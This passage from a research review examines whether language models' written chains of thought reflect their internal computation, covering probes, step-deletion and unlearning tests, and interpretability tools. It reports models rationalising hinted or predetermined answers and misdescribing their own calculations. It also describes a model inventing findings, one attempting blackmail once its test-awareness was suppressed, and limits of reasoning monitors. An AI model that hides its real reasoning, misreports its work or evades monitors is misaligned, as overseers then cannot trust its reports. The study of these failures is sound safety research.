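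Resampling also helps explain how a hint can influence a model's answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues collected 40 chains in which a model followed a professor's wrong suggestion without acknowledging it. They moved longer and longer portions of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, with no single sentence responsible. In the wider set of chains, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning" because the hint biases which steps the model writes, so a monitor looking for one false sentence might find none.

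### Scoring individual steps

A cheaper approach deletes one sentence at a time. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, define necessity as the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency as the share that recover the answer on their own. They combine the two:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If removing two of six steps changes the answer and one step is enough by itself, the score is 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28. They tested 16 models, with very different results:

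| Model | Film reviews: necessity | Film reviews: sufficiency | School mathematics: necessity | School mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B (distilled) | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of the models write decorative reasoning and that the exceptions are due to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Their sufficiency prompt contains the original question as well as the single step, so a model may score high just because it can answer without any steps. They took the steps from the visible response, which for o4-mini leaves out the hidden reasoning before it. They also classed Grok-4's reasoning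 mode as lacking this training partly because of how it behaved, so it is poor evidence about the training's effect.

The scores are also sensitive to software errors. On a news classification task, a program that misread Claude's answers produced 27% accuracy and 73% necessity. Fixing the program changed these figures to 86% and 3.5%. Kimi's results may reflect a similar error. Without written reasoning, it classified 3% of film reviews correctly, and 0% when the researchers reworded the prompt, although guessing between "positive" and "negative" should give about 50%. The researchers rule out a formatting problem, but scores so far below chance suggest a cause other than weak reasoning.

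Deleting one step also reveals little when the model has another route to the answer, as in Barez and colleagues' square-root example. Basu and Chakraborty reply that k independent routes would limit necessity to 1/k, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would require an implausible thousand routes. But 1/k is a maximum, so fewer routes are also compatible with 0.1%, and with two complete routes necessity can be zero. Their own experiment suggests that redundancy matters. Three models with supposedly decorative reasoning had necessity scores of 28–35% when reviews contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, compared with 3–18% when reviews contained a single cue.

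Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured confidence, which can fall even if the answer stays the same. They corrupted a step, cut off everything after it, and compared the model's margin in favour of the right answer with its margin after the intact chain:

confidence lost = 100 × (intact margin − corrupted margin) / |intact margin|

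If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the reported loss is greatest when the corrupted step is 70–85% of the way through the chain, and later steps contribute little. On a set of logic problems, corrupting the chain made Gemma-2-9B more confident in the right answer, though the model scored 99% with the chain intact.

That peak's location varies more than the summary implies. In their table of results, it falls anywhere from 63% to 100% of the way through the chain, and for two models on the logic problems it is the last step. Because they cut the text after each corrupted step, a small effect late in the chain may also mean that the earlier steps were already enough to determine the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) provide better support for the general idea in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They found that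 reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the chain ends, and that later steps don't change its probability.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* leaves the words alone and blocks the network's attention to parts of them. If P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer, two of its measures are

necessity = D_KL[ p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) ]

direct effect of the prompt = D_KL[ p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) ]

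The necessity measure compares the model's normal answers with those it gives when it cannot attend to the chain. The direct effect compares the normal answers with those it gives when it can attend only to the chain, and a large value means that the prompt affects the answer without going through the chain. Two other measures use gradients to estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token, then compare the prompt's share of that sensitivity with the chain's. The gradient measures ranked two models in the same order as how often they acknowledged hints, but the necessity measure ranked them in the opposite order.

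### Removing a step from the weights

A model can often reconstruct a fact deleted from its chain of thought using what it learned in training. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to remove the fact from the weights, with an unlearning test like the one Zaman and Srivastava ran. They briefly trained the model to make the content words of one step less likely, changing only the part of the feed-forward layers where models seem to store facts. Then they checked whether the model's immediate answer changed.

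To check that unlearning a step had not damaged the model in general, they asked it 20 other questions from the same set. On average, at least 94.8% of those answers stayed the same, and scores on a general exam hardly changed. Across four small models and four sets of questions, unlearning at least one step changed the answer for 22% to 71% of chains. In 12 of the 16 comparisons, unlearning changed more answers than inserting a mistake in the text did. For Llama-3-8B on one set of science questions, unlearning changed 44% of answers and inserting a mistake changed 18%.

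Tutek and colleagues treat these rates as a lower bound on faithfulness. When the answer stays the same, the explanation may have been unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have reached the answer another way. The test is narrower than the others because it includes only questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning. It can show that an explanation states knowledge the model uses when it answers immediately, but not that writing the steps produced the answer.

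Readers were also poor at spotting the steps that mattered. People's ratings of how well each step supported the answer correlated only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning that step.

### Text that helps without meaning what it says

Even if written steps improve a model's answers, their plain meaning may play no part in the improvement. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving a path, most of the models wrote a log of an A* search, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. A program could check every line of the log against the maze.

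Some models trained on the correct logs. Others trained on logs that the researchers had swapped between mazes, so that each had nothing to do with the maze it accompanied. A third group trained on paths alone. These are the results for one type of maze:

| Training data | Correct paths | Valid logs among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Paths alone | 10.0% | – |
| Correct logs and paths | 79.9% | 97.7% |
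| Swapped logs and paths | 83.3% | 0% |

On a second type of maze, models trained on swapped logs found 89.1% of paths, compared with 56.2% for those trained on correct logs. Mixing some swapped logs into the correct ones lowered accuracy at first, but it recovered as the share of swapped logs grew. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the training logs matters more than their correctness. In one case, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths improved answers while making logs less valid. The model trained on correct logs for the second type of maze went from finding 56.2% of paths to 89.1%, while its share of valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

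A swapped log contains no information about the maze, so the network must have worked out the path in its activations. Writing the log may have given it extra positions for computation, as filler does, or it may have learned something useful about mazes in general from training on logs. The experiment does not show that ordinary models write meaningless reasoning, because the models it tested had never learned human language and the researchers had deliberately trained them on irrelevant text. A pretrained 8-billion-parameter model gave largely similar results, but only after the same kind of training.

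An edit that changes the answer also doesn't prove that the model uses the words in their ordinary sense. Suppose a model uses the private code described earlier, writing 53 for 43 when it adds 17, 26 and 38. It depends on its text as much as a model that writes 43. A paraphrase would probably keep the number and leave the code intact. Changing 53 to 43, as if correcting a mistake, would reveal more. A model that reads the number in the ordinary way would then answer 81, while one that uses the code would subtract ten first and answer 71.

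## When the answer is settled before the text says so

Editing a chain of thought can show that the answer depends on it, but not when the model reached that answer. A model might choose option B at once and then write several paragraphs weighing all four options. Forced answering can reveal this, but only by interrupting the model. A researcher can instead use a probe to look for the eventual answer in the activations as the model writes.

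### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher records the activations at a chosen layer and position in many responses, and labels each record with the fact of interest, such as whether the model eventually answered yes. The simplest probes compute

p(yes) = σ(w · x)

where x is the vector of activations, w is a vector of learned weights, and σ turns their combined total into a probability. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the labels. The researcher then tests the probe on new questions.

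If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the answer but, as Ye and colleagues point out, the model may not use it. For example, if the answer to most sport questions in a data set is yes, a probe could predict those answers by detecting the topic, before the model has worked anything out. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, because it may be there in a form that the probe cannot read.

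### Three ways to read one response

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the eventual answer through the reasoning of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions.

A simple probe that read one token at a time named R1's final answer on MMLU only 31.85% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The model's leaning seems to change at particular tokens, so an arbitrary token in a long text need not carry it. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and makes its prediction from the weighted average:

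pooled vector = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₜxₜ

Here xᵢ is the activation vector at token i and aᵢ is its weight. This probe was right 87.98% of the time, averaged over all positions in the response.

A probe this flexible might be solving the questions itself. Boppana and colleagues trained another probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%, but that result was almost guaranteed because random labels give a probe nothing to learn. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, provide better evidence from the same kind of probe on Qwen3-8B. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe named the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%. They also found signs that the number of tokens a probe pools matters. When they pooled only 64 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter version of R1, the probe was right 29.4% of the time a quarter of the way through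 the reasoning, barely better than always naming the most common letter (26.7%).

Boppana and colleagues compared their probe with forced answering and with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and reported which option the model was leaning towards. They instructed the monitor not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet favour an option.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were well ahead of the monitor at first, but the monitor caught up. With R1 on GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing it. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B more than 90% probability before R1 had written anything, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and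 went through all four options three times. Goodfire, the company where most of the team works, says in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that "performative" is not meant to imply deception.

### The performativity rate

To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues plotted each method's accuracy against position in the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. They fitted a quadratic curve to each plot and compared the slopes in every 5% stretch:

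performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% while the monitor's rises from 30% to 90%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.60, so the rate, the difference between them, is 0.45. If the probe's accuracy instead rises from 35% to 85% and the monitor's from 30% to 81%, the slopes are 0.50 and 0.51, and the rate is 0.01. The same calculation works with forced answering in place of the probe.

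| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate compares slopes, so it measures how quickly the gap closes, not how wide it is. If the monitor stayed 50 points behind the probe, the rate would be zero even though the text never caught up. A constant wide gap does not explain R1's low rate on GPQA-Diamond, because the monitor and probe started at similar accuracy there. GPT-OSS's rate on that benchmark is less certain because its probe was less accurate. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-OSS's averaged 50.74% accuracy and R1's averaged 67.77%.

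The gap also depends on how cautious the monitor is about naming an answer. A monitor allowed to solve the questions itself could often have guessed the MMLU answers without reading any of the reasoning. The comparison therefore shows how late the text reveals a preference, not how well an informed reader could predict the answer.

Larger models settled earlier on the same MMLU questions. Averaged over the response, probe accuracy was 55% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion, 73% for 32 billion and 88% for the full R1, which has 671 billion. All the probes approached perfect accuracy by the end, so a higher average mostly means an earlier answer. But the four smaller models are Qwen models trained on R1's outputs, so the jump to the full R1 may reflect more than size.

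Boppana and colleagues also checked whether R1's expressions of doubt were genuine. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up about 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. These rates differ by only about a factor of two, although the paper's abstract says such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts. The team also found no consistent order between written changes of mind and shifts in the probe's prediction. Which tended to come first varied with the setting and with the size of the window they examined.

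### Stopping early

If a probe can detect that the answer is settled, software can stop the model there and save the remaining tokens. Boppana and colleagues report savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, but the saving depends on how confident the probe must be before it stops the model. Goodfire gives these results, with a threshold of 95% for R1:

| Questions | Model | Accuracy, relative to the full text | Tokens saved |
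|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.7% | 67.7% |
| MMLU | GPT-OSS-120B | 94.9% | 61.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | DeepSeek-R1 | 100.8% | 33.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2% | 26.1% |

The apparent gain on GPQA-Diamond is only about one question in a test set of 157. The losses on MMLU mean either that the later text was still correcting some answers or that the probe misread some.

Scalena and colleagues extended early stopping to problems without answer options. They forced a model to answer after every sentence to find the step where its confidence in its final answer jumped, then trained a probe to recognise when the jump had happened. On competition mathematics, a setting that stopped later kept 98% of the accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens, while one that stopped earlier kept 89% and saved 39%.

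The jump came near the middle of the text on average, but its position varied more between model families than between tasks. It came after 13–23% of the text for Google's Gemma 4 26B and after 43–68% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. But Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty mattered a lot. The two results may be compatible, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every problem that a model could solve without reasoning, and such easy questions account for most of the performative reasoning on MMLU.

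### Decoding a decision before the first word

Other researchers have looked for the answer at the last token before the reasoning starts. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on yes-or-no questions. Their probe is the difference between two averages:

w = (mean activations before a yes) − (mean activations before a no)

They scored each new question by how closely its activations pointed in the direction of w. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

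| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most. Its AUROC there ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 across the five models, compared with at least 0.98 on anachronisms.

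Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether two reasoning models would call a software tool. Before the first word of reasoning, the probes' AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.95 in three. Some of that performance may come from the prompt. For example, if the user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, a probe could detect the mismatch and predict the outcome even if the model had not yet decided.

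Both teams tried to show that the models use what the probes detect. They added a multiple of the probe-like direction to the activations,

new activations = old activations + αw

and checked whether the decision changed. With the strongest push, Esakkiraja and colleagues reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions in reasoning mode, whereas a direction taken from an unrelated task reversed none. One model had declined to play "Baby Shark" because it had no tool for playing music. Under steering, it argued its way to setting the volume to 100. Cox and colleagues made a model claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball in order to justify the answer they had pushed it towards.

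The experiments show that these directions influence decisions, and that a model will write a justification for a decision imposed on it. But both teams kept adding the direction while the model wrote, so the results don't show that the decision was fixed before the reasoning.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (*Catching rationalization in the act*, 2026) used probes to study the effect of planted hints in responses that never mentioned the hint. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes predicted whether the hint would change its answer, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. They also compared probes with GPT-5-nano as a monitor on the narrower task of distinguishing answers that the hint had changed from answers that would have matched it anyway. A probe used before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all of it, and a probe used at the end did better. GPT-5-nano is a small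 model, so a stronger monitor might narrow that difference.

In one test, a probe on Qwen3-8B identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning, close to 25% (chance) in the middle, and 95% near the end. A probe applied only to the middle would have missed the hint, even though the model could still access it through attention to earlier positions.

### Whether an early answer is a decision

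Models encode their answers before they write any reasoning on some tasks but not on others, although *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that they do. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed two models on 12 tasks, including judging whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. As one model counted through the list, the probe was right 51% of the time after the second-to-last digit and 97% after the last. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found that models work out the answers to multi-step arithmetic while writing, not while reading the question. Both results match what the argument from necessity predicts for serial work.

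A model may also put off a decision it could make immediately. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that decides whether to intervene or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier given only the text. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976. With reasoning switched off, it was 0.997 at the same point in the prompt as the first measurement, because the model had to decide at once.

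Even when a probe succeeds early, it may be detecting a first guess. Xu and colleagues found early signs of the answer on knowledge questions, but on almost every task these were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond immediately. In a Python syntax example from Boppana and colleagues, the probe reached 90% confidence in option B. At step 38, R1's reasoning text mentioned a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and R1 changed its answer. Software that stopped the model at 90% confidence would have returned the wrong option.

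Cox and colleagues' results also show that an answer can be predictable without being final. For Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms, the probe's AUROC was 1.000, yet reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 75.2% to 87.0%. At least a tenth of its final answers must have differed from the ones it gave without reasoning, so the probe was probably not detecting a finished decision. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a misleading argument, every model changed more than half of its answers on that task.

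Scalena and colleagues observed such revisions directly: in many responses, a model under forced answering gave one or more confident answers that it later abandoned. They count these as intermediate guesses and place the commitment at the jump to the final answer, so the answer stays the same after the commitment partly by definition. Someone watching the model write would not know whether the latest confident answer was the last. Their probe had to detect the commitment without access to the rest of the response, and the share of responses in which it did so too early was usually less than a fifth.

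The text after that point may be checking the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most reflections after a first candidate answer confirmed it, and that the share correcting a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. But a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, so a low correction rate does not show that the checks are fake. Von Recum and colleagues found that models often recovered from errors planted in their reasoning, which suggests that checks can work when there is a mistake to find. Goodfire accepts that a model trained only for accuracy may be right to keep reasoning when it is already confident. However, *First Try Matters* also found that models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is difficult to explain if the purpose of reflection is to catch mistakes.

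Multiple choice makes early decoding easier, because the probe has only four letters to choose from and a slight leaning toward one is enough to beat chance. But having few options cannot fully explain early decoding. The probes found little or nothing early on in GPQA-Diamond, which also has four options, or in the odd-or-even task, which has only two possible answers. Scalena and colleagues also found early commitment on open-ended mathematics.

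A probe may also pick up the option that the model is about to mention, because the activations just before a name have to contain whatever is needed to produce it. Han and colleagues tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers, at the point just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time. Another, trained at the same positions to predict the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, when chance was 18.6%. On MMLU with Qwen3-8B, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option, even before the model had mentioned any letter. Han and colleagues can't tell what caused the reversal, because the model, task, probe and positions all differed. The MMLU result supports the view that the answer is present early for recall questions like those in *Reasoning Theater*. On other tasks, a researcher would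 need to run the same comparison before treating a successful probe as evidence that the model had already settled on an answer.

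## Comparing the written steps with the steps inside the network

A probe for the final answer can show when a model has settled on it, but not how the model reached it. To check a written calculation against the one the network performs, a researcher has to find the network's intermediate steps, often without knowing in advance what they are.

### Tracing a calculation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked for such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyming sound. For a given prompt, the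 researchers calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output, dropped the weak links and grouped similar features by hand. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, describes the substitute rather than the model itself, so they checked it by suppressing or swapping features in the real model and observing whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

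For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin at the same time, an example of the parallel processing that Barez and colleagues describe.

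The model also used parallel paths for addition. When it added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum, while another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that its last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the one, add the tens.

This explanation is false, but the model wrote it after the answer, so it isn't a chain of thought and cannot have helped produce the answer. Writing it required only knowledge of how people explain addition. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their own judgments in much the same way. The example shows that a model can misreport a calculation it has already finished, as Hao and colleagues' models did when asked about the missing Einstein. We can't infer much from this example about steps written before an answer, because those steps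 can influence the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three chains of thought that came before the answer. In each, the model had to find a number, multiply it by five and round down:

| Number to find | What the model wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | 0.8 | It used the square root of 64 |
| cos(23423) | A value it claimed to have got from a calculator | It guessed |
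| cos(23423), after the user suggested a final answer of 4 | 0.8 | It worked backwards from the 4 |

The model had no calculator and could not work out the cosine directly. The true value is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. In the third case, the written steps go from 0.8 to 4, but the network had produced 0.8 because five times 0.8 is 4. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news item about the research, says the text rationalises an incorrect solution.

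A reader could not have detected this from the form of the text, which closely resembles the genuine calculation with √0.64. An editing test might have missed it too, because if an experimenter had changed the written 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well have multiplied 0.6 by five. Its answer would then depend on the written step, even though the text misrepresents where that step came from.

A reader commenting on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's blog post about this work, points out that the model also works towards a chosen ending when it writes poetry. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the next line, and it then wrote a line that led to that word. This is harmless in a poem but misleading in a calculation, because readers assume the steps produced the result.

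Written text can also give the model information that the network has not yet put together. In one prompt, the first letters of the words in a phrase spelled "BOMB", and the user asked how to make one. Separate features pushed the output towards each letter, but they never combined into the concept of a bomb. The model could connect the request with a bomb only after writing the word, and it refused only after writing a sentence of its answer.

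The researchers selected all these examples from their successes. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Their graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't show why the model attended to one part of the text rather than another. The traced calculations show that a chain of thought that seems to run forwards can hide backward reasoning, but not how often this happens.

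### The Jacobian lens

An attribution graph takes considerable work for each prompt. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheaper tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an internal state disposes a model to write, now or later. They used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It works in three steps:

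1. Take the activation vector at one layer and one position. Calculate how a tiny change to each of its numbers would change the vector that leaves the last layer, both at that position and at every later one. These rates of change form a matrix known as a Jacobian.
2. Average the matrices over many positions and 1,000 varied prompts, which leaves one matrix for each layer.
3. To read a new activation vector, multiply it by its layer's matrix, apply the model's usual output step and list the top-scoring tokens.

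In symbols,

Jₗ = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t) ]

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm(Jₗ h) )

where h(l, t) is the activation vector at layer l and position t, t′ is any position from t onwards, and E is the average. The function norm rescales the vector, W gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

A pattern might make "spider" more likely in one prompt because of something peculiar to that prompt. Averaging over many contexts keeps mainly the effects that hold in general. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out Jₗ and applies the output step directly, which works well only in late layers.

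The lens gives every token its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that are sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation vector accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The lens's word lists are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mainly predict the next token. Intermediate steps appear in the layers between.

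### Reasoning in unwritten words

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. To test whether the model used "spider" to reach its answer, the researchers measured the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and swapped them, leaving everything else unchanged. The model then answered "6".

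Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unwritten intermediate word for another from the same category produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model seems to have used the intermediate word to find the answer, because swapping that word took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the swap worked because the direction for "ant" already contained some of the direction for "6".

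The researchers also built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part held only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer as intended in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the change from spreading back into the J-space.

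The lens can also reveal calculations that don't appear in the text. Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 immediately, and 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As it wrote "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

However, swaps often fail. When the researchers exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question, the answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't match the lens's directions.

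### What the model can do without them

Gurnee and colleagues tested what depends on these unwritten words by removing the ten most active directions at every position, over a range of layers. They left in place the directions for words the model was about to write, to disrupt its reasoning rather than its output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than Haiku 4.5's. But the model still wrote fluently, and did about as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage.

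The loss on school mathematics problems was much smaller when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this to mean that the written steps store some of the intermediate results, which is their role in the argument from necessity. The design may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers left a result in place if the model was about to write it down, but could remove the same result when the model was not writing it out.

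Swapping single words in the J-space similarly affected some tasks but not others. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there, Sonnet 4.5 identified the language of a Spanish passage as French. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the swap changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. It could also break lines at the right width without a character count appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared there, and swapping them changed the answer.

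Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes it as necessary for higher-order thinking but not for recalling simple facts. However, TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, was among the tests on which performance fell below Haiku 4.5's.

A model could therefore have put some of its unwritten reasoning into words. If the J-space contains "spider" and the text does not, the model had a verbal form for the idea but didn't write it. Much of the other processing has no verbal form as it happens, so even a model that wrote down everything in its J-space would leave out most of its computation. The model's reports also seem to come from the J-space. When the researchers asked the model to think of an item and then name it, swapping the J-space part of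 a concept put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the concept.

### When the two disagree

Some mismatches between the text and the J-space involve information a monitor would want. In one audit, a tester gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results about Anthropic. The model ignored them and reported different, invented findings, while the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". In another test, the researchers began Sonnet 4.5's reply with the option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, yet the model argued for that option in 88% of cases.

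A concept can be active inside the network because the model has to keep it out of the text. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes an experiment in which a passage implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name a different country. When the researchers removed "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space, the model named France by mistake about five times as often. It could still name France on request almost as well as before.

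In the blackmail scenario described earlier, Sonnet 4.5's reasoning stated that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", such statements appeared in only 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused on ethical grounds in most of the altered runs. The written remarks therefore matched an internal state that affected behaviour. The intervention removed both that state and nearly all the remarks, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether writing the remarks had a separate effect.

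The researchers also used training to test the link between the model's words and its silent reasoning. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. This training also changed its behavior on later tasks that nobody interrupted. Its score for dishonesty about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 is the worst. When the researchers removed the ethics-related directions that had become more active, the score rose to 0.22.

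### Limits of the lens, and the comparison with people

Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates them, and some lists make no sense to a reader. The researchers do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring, because a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space.

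The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the study. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work without awareness, and a person becomes conscious of information when a shared "workspace" makes it available to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space a landmark, and they exchanged drafts and suggestions with the researchers who made it. They note that human introspection is genuine but largely limited to slow, serial thought, as Ericsson and Simon argued, and suggest that the J-space has a similar limitation. They give the example of the model that misdescribed its addition, but say that the evidence for the parallel is still thin.

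They also stress that the brain can sustain a thought by passing signals round in loops, whereas the model's only loop runs through the text it writes. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that the written text could count as part of the workspace, with a narrow channel at each token. If so, writing might help a model keep track of more items, as well as adding serial depth. When Sonnet 4.5 read long lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at once. This limit is not strict, because attention can also retrieve earlier activations.

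### Testing for shared concepts

Much of this work studied models that were not writing out their reasoning. Other researchers have directly compared chains of thought with internal states, but only in models with up to about 14 billion parameters.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked whether a model uses the same concepts when it answers immediately as when it reasons first. They ran five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on four sets of questions, once with a chain of thought and once without. At the position of the answer, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features, to list the concepts active in each run. They then subtracted the shared concepts from the run without written reasoning:

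Δp = P(answer | original activations) − P(answer | activations without shared concepts)

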